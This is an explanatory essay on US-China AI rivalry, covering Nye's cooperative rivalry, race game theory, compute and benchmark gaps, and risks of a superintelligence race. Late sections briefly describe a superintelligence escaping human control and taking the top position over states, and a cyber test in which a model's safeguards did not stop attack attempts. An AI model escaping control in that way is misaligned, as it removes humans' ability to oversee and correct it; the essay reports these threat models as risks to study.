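# Cooperative rivalry between unequal AI powers

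## What cooperative rivalry means, and why unequal growth makes it hard

Cooperative rivalry is a relationship in which two powers keep competing but cooperate where neither can manage a shared danger alone. The American political scientist Joseph Nye used the term in November 2018 for relations between the United States and China. The two countries now also compete over artificial intelligence, which they are developing at different speeds and in different ways. Scholars of international relations have long asked whether rivals can cooperate while their relative strength is changing, and they built most of their tools for answering that question with warships and nuclear missiles in mind.

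*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. *Frontier AI* means the most capable models at a given date. *Superintelligence* is AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly every field (the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI in general). The *leader* is the state ahead in the capability under discussion, and the *follower* is the state behind. The United States currently leads in frontier AI, though by how much depends on the measure. The *capability gap* is the difference between the best systems of the leader and those of the follower. The *lag* is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. If progress speeds up, the gap widens even when the lag stays at one year, because the leader gets more done in that year.

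### Nye's term

When Nye visited Beijing in October 2018, people kept asking him whether a harsh speech by Vice President Mike Pence had declared a new Cold War. In *The Cooperative Rivalry of US-China Relations*, Nye (2018) replied that the comparison was misleading. The United States and the Soviet Union had aimed tens of thousands of nuclear weapons at each other and had almost no trade or cultural ties. China had a much smaller nuclear force, half a trillion dollars of annual trade with the United States, and more than 350,000 students there. In Nye's view, neither country threatened the other's existence, and neither could solve problems such as climate change and infectious disease alone. He concluded that American security would require power *with* China as well as power *over* it.

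Nye wanted the United States to keep its alliances in Asia and its technological lead, so cooperative rivalry falls well short of partnership. In an interview with China-US Focus, he described the limits on Huawei and on the most sensitive chip exports as selective decoupling, and objected only to broad decoupling. He said alliances would discourage Chinese bullying but were not meant to stop Chinese growth, which is how he distinguished his policy from Cold War containment. He granted that competing and cooperating at the same time looks inconsistent, and thought that saying so openly would make policymakers think harder about strategy.

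Nye later used the word "oxymoron" in *The logic of US-China competition*, a spring 2021 essay, where he wrote that the relationship would need "equal attention to both sides of the oxymoron" and that this would not be easy. He feared that one side would crowd out the other, and in July 2023 he told China Daily (2023) that the rivalry was getting too much of the attention. In the 2021 essay, he also included AI among the shared dangers, quoting the technology expert Richard Danzig, who listed AI systems alongside pathogens and computer viruses as things that one country might release by accident and that might harm another.

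Nye's favourite precedents are easier cases for cooperation than AI. Writing for China-US Focus, he recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the United Nations programme that eradicated smallpox. Neither superpower gave up a military advantage by vaccinating people. The AI systems that create the shared danger may also offer an advantage, so a government cannot easily separate cooperation from competition.

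Nye's optimism also depended on the United States having more time to adjust than Britain had. He pointed out in 2018 that Germany had overtaken Britain in industrial production by 1900, whereas China's economy, measured in dollars, was three-fifths the size of America's. In *Not destined for war*, Nye (2023) called cooperative rivalry "a sustainable goal" provided that the United States maintained its alliances and avoided demonizing China or relying on bad historical analogies. He did not include the speed of shifts in the balance of power among these conditions.

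### Why states race when they would rather not

No world government protects states, so each looks after its own safety, and many of the steps it takes make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of this problem. Its naval example shows how the problem works between states in different positions. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain closer to Berlin. He left out the danger the Germans saw, which was that the Royal Navy could seize their colonies and cut off their trade. Britain needed a big navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy threatened Germany whatever Britain intended.

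According to Jervis, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the country had that margin of safety, while advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. But a margin that comes from strength does not resolve the dilemma, because the same strength lets a state exploit others, who then arm. Jervis expected cooperation to be easier where defence has the advantage over attack and where each side can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. General-purpose AI makes the second condition hard to meet, because a model that finds software flaws can be used either to repair them or to exploit them.

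Game theorists simplify the decision into a table. Two states, A and B, each choose between holding back and racing. Each state ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the table lists A's ranking first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race, and each gets its third choice when both could have had their second. Trust doesn't solve this, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back could get its first choice by racing. Changing the payoffs can help, and so can repeating the game, which lets each state punish cheating later.

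Repeated interaction cannot sustain cooperation when one rival can permanently remove the other's ability to retaliate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon imagined two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. However long they expect to live side by side, the threat of later punishment cannot hold them to a truce, because a dead gunslinger cannot punish the other. A race for superintelligence would pose the same problem if the winner gained a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others.

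| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's hunters, who will catch a stag if all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Here both states like mutual restraint best, and A races only if it fears that B will. If we treat the rankings as numerical payoffs, A should hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Fearon found it farfetched that two states would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem, since they could simply talk. That seems right, but Jervis had partly answered it by noting that a government cannot bind its successors, so even a sincere assurance may not hold once the people who gave it leave office.

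| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, named after two drivers speeding towards each other, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both. Each state does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so a state that expects its rival to hold back will race, and each has a reason to commit to racing early and visibly. By the same arithmetic as before, A should race whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to hold back. So reassuring a rival that you will hold back, which would encourage it to do the same in a stag hunt, can encourage it to race in chicken.

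Which table applies depends on what governments believe about AI. A government that expects a safe and decisive prize for the winner is in something like a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects a superintelligence built in a hurry to escape everyone's control may see a stag hunt or a game of chicken. Formal models of an AI race replace these rankings with explicit probabilities. The two governments may also disagree. If B has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and A has those of the stag hunt, B races, and A, knowing this, races too.

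A government can also leave a possible outcome out of the table. Jervis reproduced a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author favoured building a line after weighing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but he did not consider the case in which neither did.

### Who gains more, and what arms control is for

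Cooperation can fail even when both sides would gain from it. Suppose a deal to share safety research is worth 3 to state A and 5 to state B. Both gain in absolute terms, but if A cares only about its position relative to B, the deal leaves it 2 worse off. If both states think this way, each will reject any deal the other wants.

Scholars long disagreed about how far states think this way. Neoliberal institutionalists held that states mostly look to their own gains and that international institutions can help them cooperate. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco replied that they had misread how the absence of a world government inhibits cooperation. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less among several, and much less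 when the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed the concern to the constraints states face rather than to fixed preferences. On that view, a rival's extra gain should worry a state to the extent that the rival can turn it into a threat. AI competition between the United States and China is uncomfortably close to the case where Snidal found cooperation most obstructed, because there are two main competitors and the technology has obvious military uses.

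Arms control grew out of the claim that even military rivals can cooperate. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined its essential feature as recognising a common interest and the possibility of "reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments". The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, lists their aims for it as avoiding a war that neither side wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence of a war if one comes. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, stressed how odd this sounded at the time, because Schelling and Halperin found the common interest in military policy itself, where most people saw only conflict.

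States also sign such agreements for less noble reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) separates three motives, disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. Two unequal powers might therefore accept the same limit for different reasons, the follower to stop falling behind and the leader to keep its lead.

The classic theory offered little on that point. As Jervis observed, it treated the adversaries as essentially identical, each fearing a surprise attack. A new difficulty arises when one of them grows faster than the other.

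### The commitment problem

A state that is growing stronger has trouble making a credible promise not to use its strength later. Even if both sides understand this, and neither misjudges the situation or hides its motives, they may still end up in a war that leaves them both worse off. Fearon classed preventive war, which a declining state starts before its position gets worse, as a *commitment problem* of this kind.

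In a small example of the mechanism, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Either can start a decisive war, which lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 and gives the winner the whole prize from then on. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second.

If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.9 of a total prize of 2, less the cost of war, or 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. If it waits, it gets at most the entire first-period prize, worth 1. In the second period the rising state would win a war with probability 0.8, so it can secure 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves at most 0.3 for the declining state. Waiting therefore yields at most 1.3, less than the 1.7 expected from fighting now, so the declining state attacks.

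War destroys 0.2 of the total, so both states would prefer a peaceful split that gives the rising state 0.25 and its rival 1.75. The rising state expects only 0.1 from a war today. But to deliver 1.75, it would have to hand over the whole first prize and then three-quarters of the second, by which time it could get 0.7 by fighting. It would break the promise, and its rival knows that.

| Declining state's chance of winning now | Its chance in the second period | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
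| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | War |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Peace is possible |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | Peace is possible |

In the middle row, the declining state ends up just as weak, but it has less to gain from fighting today, so concessions in the first period can persuade it not to fight. In the last row, the state still starts with a strength of 0.9 but declines more slowly.

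Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave the general condition. Write M₁ for what the rising state can secure by fighting, M₂ for what the declining state can secure, B for the value of everything they have to divide, and δ for the weight they put on the next period relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is how much the rising state's power grows in one period, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states save by not fighting. In the example's war case, with δ = 1, the rising state's power grows by 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.7, while the surplus is only 0.2.

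The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. A rising state can keep the peace by making concessions from what it has today, but it cannot commit to giving up strength it has yet to acquire. It has many periods in which to make concessions if its strength grows slowly, but only one if the strength arrives all at once. In the version of Powell's model with endless periods, where war destroys a tenth of the prize and both states are very patient, a one-period shift of more than about eleven percentage points in the probability of victory is enough to cause war. Patience lowers this threshold, because a declining state that cares a great deal about the distant future will not accept one good period as compensation for a weaker position later.

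Chadefaux (2011) asked in *Bargaining over power* why a rising state doesn't calm its rival by limiting its own future power. States have done this by creating demilitarized zones or abandoning arms programmes. An agreed limit on AI development would be a similar bargain, but it would reassure a rival only if that rival could check compliance.

Whether power shifts gradually or suddenly would also matter. Powell discusses an earlier result of Fearon's about states bargaining over territory that adds to military strength. As long as each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the states never fight, and the stronger side gains ground step by step. War becomes a danger when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, makes the odds jump. Compute looks more like ordinary territory, since a few thousand chips more or less change little. A threshold at which AI systems suddenly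 conferred overwhelming power would create the same danger as the mountain pass, but nobody knows whether such a threshold exists.

In *An Economic Theory of War*, however, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid economic shifts in power "exceedingly rare". For ordinary growth, that supports Nye's view that the United States has time. AI would be an exception only if capability gaps can open or close much faster than economies grow, and if states can quickly turn a better model into usable power. If both conditions hold, either country could be in the declining state's position. The leader might see its advantage shrinking as the follower catches up, or a follower that can still defend itself today might expect the leader's next systems to put it at a permanent disadvantage.

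## The American and Chinese paths of AI development

The United States leads China in frontier models and, by a much wider margin, in compute. China leads in new power stations and industrial robots, and its companies let anyone download many of their best models. Estimates of the gap between them therefore vary widely, and analysts disagree about whether a lead in one area will eventually spread to the others.

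### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into one index. American companies have built every model at the top of that index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier.

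The gap looks small in percentage terms. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) summarised in April, put the gap at 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of around 3%.

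These percentages are consistent with the estimates in months. If one model correctly answers all 100 questions on a test and another answers 97, their scores differ by 3%, even if it took a year of progress to solve the last three.

The comparison also depends on the choice of test. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 did much worse in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The British and American institutes tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models exploited an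 average of 20 flaws well enough to run arbitrary code, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

Analysts disagree about the trend as well. In September, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Chinese laboratories were closing the gap by being more efficient. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said that Chinese models might lag by up to nine months. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) described the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months, as Washington and the American laboratories tried to stop Chinese developers from using smuggled chips, renting chips abroad and training on American models' outputs. The accounts of a narrowing gap and a widening one could both be right, because developers had trained September's models with chips and data they already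 had.

All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test. OpenAI scrapped a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, one of several setbacks listed in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). If an American laboratory withholds its best model for six months, the measured lag can shrink by as much as six months without any Chinese progress. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too. The published lag becomes a less reliable measure of the balance between the two states as companies on either side withhold more.

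The lag doesn't measure price or access either. Many of the leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, which means anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release. Chinese models can also be cheap. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability and found the Chinese model more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks. For a company that wants to translate documents or answer customers' questions, cost may matter more than being eight months behind the frontier.

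### Chips and electricity

The American lead in compute is much larger, though estimates of the ratio range from 5:1 to 9:1. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gave the United States about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15%. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the Stanford political scientist and former Pentagon official Colin Kahl wrote that American companies controlled roughly 70% and Chinese companies around 10%. The writer Dan Wang also put the ratio at about 7:1 in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, and Parrack put it at 9:1 in October.

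Some of this spread comes from counting different things, since an American company can own chips in another country. Some of it may reflect a growing gap, as Wang believes. Chinese developers also use chips they rent abroad or smuggle in, so their real supply is hard to know. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot enforce its rules without something like a requirement that sellers identify their customers.

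*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in November 2026, shows how researchers estimate compute from outside. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the site, in Inner Mongolia, to work out how much heat the visible cooling equipment could remove, and from that how much power the buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% (3% to 12%) of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

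Power figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) make it possible to divide this difference into two parts.

| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power in operation | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| Computing capacity, in H100 equivalents | 81,000 | about 1.1 million | 14 |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,200 | 2.5 |

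Colossus 2 has more than five times as much electrical power as Horinger and gets about two and a half times as much computing out of each megawatt. China could compensate for inefficient chips by using more electricity, but only if it had enough chips. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 1.5 million chips of the two types that Cottier and Bye think are at Horinger. All of those chips together would provide less computing power than Colossus 2. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

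Comparing the largest sites somewhat exaggerates the national gap. Horinger has a fourteenth of Colossus 2's capacity, while China as a whole has between a fifth and a ninth of America's compute. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle draws about 1,037 megawatts, more than Colossus 2. But Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Epoch expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

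China is far ahead in electricity. According to Wang, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, and has 39 nuclear plants under construction while the United States has none. Yew and Wen think this could help China narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). For now it can't help much, because chips are the scarce input in China. It would matter more if Huawei's output grew quickly or if American construction stalled. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, about 2% of US GDP, and warns that grid capacity, permits and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints.

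### Factories and armed forces

Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, point to Chinese "dark factories" that run day and night without workers, and to Beijing's hope that automation will make up for an ageing workforce. But most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and use little AI. The number of robots is therefore a much better measure of how much machinery China could connect to improved AI than of how well AI already works there. Caixin's digest of the AI Index gives a 12% success rate for robots on real-world tasks, so the technology that would make China's robots a decisive asset is still immature.

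Military adoption is harder to measure because both armed forces keep so much of it secret. Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into military capability, because the state directs civilian companies and the armed forces to work together. They say American procurement is slow and security agencies lack early access to the newest models. Segal likewise counts the stable relationship between the Communist Party and Chinese technology firms as a strength. His American example is the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. But at the time, the United States was using the company's frontier model, Claude, to support military operations in Iran. These accounts don't establish which country's forces have gained more from AI.

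### What the two governments want

In July 2025 the Trump administration released an action plan under the heading "Winning the AI Race". Kahl reads it as treating AI like the space race, with one finish line and one winner who collects the economic, military and geopolitical rewards. Leadership at the frontier was central to the plan, but it also covered adoption and called for exporting complete packages of American AI technology to allies.

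A month later, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI Plus" guidelines for putting AI into industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. They call for more than 70% of the relevant parts of the economy and society to have adopted new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan attributes this emphasis on adoption to both Beijing's policy and the constraints on Chinese industry. While American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, he sees Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption and physical machines.

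It is less clear whether China's leaders also want AGI or superintelligence. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan said that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* takes a similar view, and adds that Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they learn. The Politburo did call for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, but translators render the phrase as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so the call doesn't establish that China's leaders want AGI.

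The laboratories have been more explicit about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a beginning and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Such statements help to attract engineers and investors, and Alibaba's planned spending is modest compared with Microsoft's. The Brookings version of Chan's testimony gives figures of $53 billion over three years for Alibaba and roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone for Microsoft. Still, China's emphasis on adoption does not prove that nobody there is pursuing AGI. Wang notes that some Chinese researchers believe combining models with robots is a better route to general intelligence than building ever better models.

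China would behave much the same today whether it lacked chips or lacked interest in superintelligence, but its behaviour would differ if it obtained more chips. A government that had never wanted superintelligence would give up little by agreeing not to build it, whereas one that merely lacked the means might sign the same agreement and change its mind later. American officials cannot easily tell which they face. Chinese officials are trying to end the chip shortage. According to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026), Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centres in May 2026 and called for self-reliance and for domestic hardware and software that are easy to use.

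### Will a lead in one area carry over into the others?

Kahl expects neither country to win outright. He argues that the competition is splitting into separate contests over models, compute, global technical standards and the use of AI in physical systems, and that an edge in one doesn't guarantee an edge in the others. American companies may keep the best models and sell the most advanced services while Chinese companies supply cheaper technology to much of the world and put AI into machines and infrastructure. He calls this an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity. In his view, Trump's December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers made this outcome more likely, because good enough chips would help Chinese companies in the areas where they don't need the best model. Kahl concludes that the United States should prepare for a long competition and engage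 China on shared risks, a position close to Nye's cooperative rivalry.

The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI speeds up everything else, including the research that produces the next generation of AI. Anthropic's 2026 policy paper treats leadership in models, adoption and global distribution as parts of a single commanding position, and recommends tighter controls on compute to secure it by 2028. Anthropic would gain commercially from an American lead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts more weight on total compute than on model scores. Its forecast that China would probably match American models in 2025 did not come true on Epoch's index, but this hardly weakens the argument about compute.

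Parrack quantifies this argument. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but he estimates that it does research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of the advantage, because researchers can't simply divide a project among ever more machines. Once models are finished, however, nine times the compute can run about nine times as many AI workers of equal quality, in the economy or in the armed forces.

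The American advantage in compute for running AI can grow further if China tries to keep up in research. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China devotes half a unit to research and an American laboratory uses the same amount, China has 0.5 units left for running AI and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack therefore thinks the United States has room to slow its frontier research. He considers its lead of a few months in models fragile because China could erase much of it overnight by stealing a model.

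The better case against Kahl starts from compute, which Kahl himself calls America's most significant advantage. The disagreement is over what compute can do. Nine times as many AI workers would be a huge advantage in writing software, analysing intelligence or running simulated experiments. They would add less in a shipyard that lacks machine tools, at least until they had designed the tools and someone had built them. Parrack's nine-to-one ratio also assumes that both countries get the same work out of a unit of compute. If Chinese models needed half as much compute as American ones for the same task, America's advantage in AI labour would fall to four and a half to one.

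Wang used to think that China was better placed in the long run because it would have almost every other advantage once it solved its chip shortage. He now expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones, and he has grown more worried about China's weak economy and its government's treatment of entrepreneurs. Ten years would be a long time to wait if AI research accelerates. JPMorganChase, however, warns against fixating on fast-moving events and neglecting slower ones.

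Kahl's account fits the present evidence well, because the United States is ahead in models and compute and China is ahead in electricity and robots. His forecast depends on physical bottlenecks lasting longer than the American lead in compute. The bottlenecks may not last that long if AI comes to do most AI research and then most engineering.

### Dependence, bargaining and uneven danger

Other countries have to decide whose chips and models to use. Segal calls the AI world bipolar, and says the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to escape dependence by specialising in part of the supply chain. If advanced models can improve themselves, he thinks these middle powers may never catch up. They would depend on companies as well as governments, since an AI firm could cut off a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

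Both powers have reasons to seek such dependence. The White House adviser David Sacks, whom Kahl and Mitre quote, defined success by market share: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The *stack* includes everything from chips and data centres up to models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, likewise wants the United States to export advanced compute to everyone but China. Kahl and Mitre worry that American investors favour rich partners and leave poorer countries to China, which offers subsidised infrastructure and good enough systems. Export restrictions can also push customers towards China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that a Biden administration rule limiting chip sales to countries such as Malaysia and India might encourage the rival Chinese stack it was meant to prevent.

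A country can use AI technology from both blocs. A government can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, and it keeps the model even if relations with Beijing worsen, whereas a customer of an American cloud service can lose access within hours. For a country that fears being cut off, the weaker Chinese model may be the safer choice, which gives China more influence abroad than its models' benchmark rankings would suggest.

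The imbalance gives each power something to withhold from the other. The United States and its allies control the best chips, and China controls much of the supply of rare earths and other materials. The two sides have already bargained over these supplies. According to SemiAnalysis, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the United States had to resume Nvidia chip sales to restart Chinese shipments of such materials. Cutting off materials does damage sooner than cutting off chips, because a factory that runs out of rare-earth magnets soon stops, while chips already bought keep running for years. Both measures become less effective with use, because each cut-off gives the other side a reason to build its own supply.

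In cyber conflict, a weaker model can still do serious damage. The British and American institutes also asked models to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded from this that it could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own. They had switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, while Kimi K3's safeguards were on and did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from the public version of a stronger American model. Parrack expects superior compute to let the United States field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. That would help a hospital or a water company only if someone installed the defenders there. Beijing would also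 have to assume that the same systems could attack.

African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* argues that the world would be safer if China caught up. The programme models four possible futures for the world up to 2050. In its business-as-usual forecast, China's economy is 22% larger than America's by 2050. In its worst scenario, a series of conflicts that AI eventually wages in cyberspace instead of on physical battlefields, China's economy is 60% larger. These forecasts of economic size don't test whether an equal rivalry is safer than an unequal one. For that claim, the article relies on history. The only country to use nuclear weapons did so when no other country had them, and the superpowers negotiated controls after the Soviet Union had achieved parity.

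The analogy is weaker than it looks. The article cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example of the benefits of parity, but the United States then had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could still deter an attack because even a few surviving weapons would have done intolerable damage. Catching up also has dangers, since Powell's condition for war concerns how fast power shifts, and a follower can reach parity only through such a shift. A follower in AI might be safe without parity if it kept some comparable means of retaliation. Its nuclear arsenal might be enough, unless the leader's AI became able to disable it.

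## A race to superintelligence between a leader and a follower

To gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed follower, the leader in AI would have to overcome the follower's nuclear deterrent, which is much harder than building a better model. But if the follower waited to see whether the leader could do this, it might find out too late, so the prospect alone could provoke a war.

### How a lead could become decisive

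The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and then criticises the usual account of how AI could provide one. On this account, once AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps build a better one. If this feedback is strong enough to cause an *intelligence explosion*, a small head start becomes a large capability gap. The leader's systems then speed up science and industry, and the leader turns its economic and technological superiority into military superiority.

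*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews how that last step might work against a nuclear power. AI might locate the follower's missile submarines and mobile launchers so well that the leader could destroy them all at once. It might help build a missile defence that no warhead could get through. It could also make cyberattacks on the follower's command systems more effective. Fearon thinks such schemes could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The follower has the easier task, since only a few of its weapons need to survive, while the leader has to find nearly all of them.

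Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a slight lead would be enough to give a state power over its rival. Suppose AI advances through numbered levels of capability. Advocates of racing seem to imagine a level that gives its owner power over everyone one level below. If progress is more continuous, a state might need to reach level 30 while its rival is still at level 15, and the rival would have many chances to prevent that. It could steal the leader's model, train on the model's outputs or sabotage the leader's data centres. On a five-point security scale, they rate AI companies in 2025 at two or three, well short of what would stop a determined state from stealing a model. An intelligence explosion might widen the gap too fast for these measures to work, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no state would have the advantage.

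Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that a decisive advantage would have to be even greater. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet it failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. To impose its values on China without causing morally unacceptable harm, it would need a much larger advantage than it had in those wars. If neither country gained such an advantage, both might end the race with powerful military AI and no more security than before, in a standoff like the nuclear one.

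That is a good argument against expecting world domination, but a follower can feel threatened without expecting to be occupied. A leader that could destroy the follower's nuclear forces could also dictate terms on Taiwan or trade.

### Why the follower might strike first

Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race to superintelligence: a state may lose the race, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the winning AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. Scholars call the absence of a world government *anarchy*. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy and put itself at the top. If the superintelligence escaped human control, it might take the top position instead.

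Hierarchy would make the commitment problem as severe as possible, because other states could no longer enforce any promise the winner had made. In Powell's terms, the rising state's power would grow enormously in a single step. Nuclear weapons allow peace to survive a larger shift in power, because both sides gain a great deal by avoiding such a destructive war. A preventive attack therefore makes most sense to a follower that thinks it can keep the war small.

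Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a follower might attack the leader's data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, gambling that the leader would not answer with nuclear weapons. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. In their view, the leader could avoid a serious risk of war only if the follower did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the leader had got, or thought it had a good chance of winning the race itself. A follower that doesn't understand the stakes is not racing, so the leader has no need to race either. A project that needs so many chips and so much electricity is hard to keep secret. And if the race were close enough for the follower to think it could win, the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

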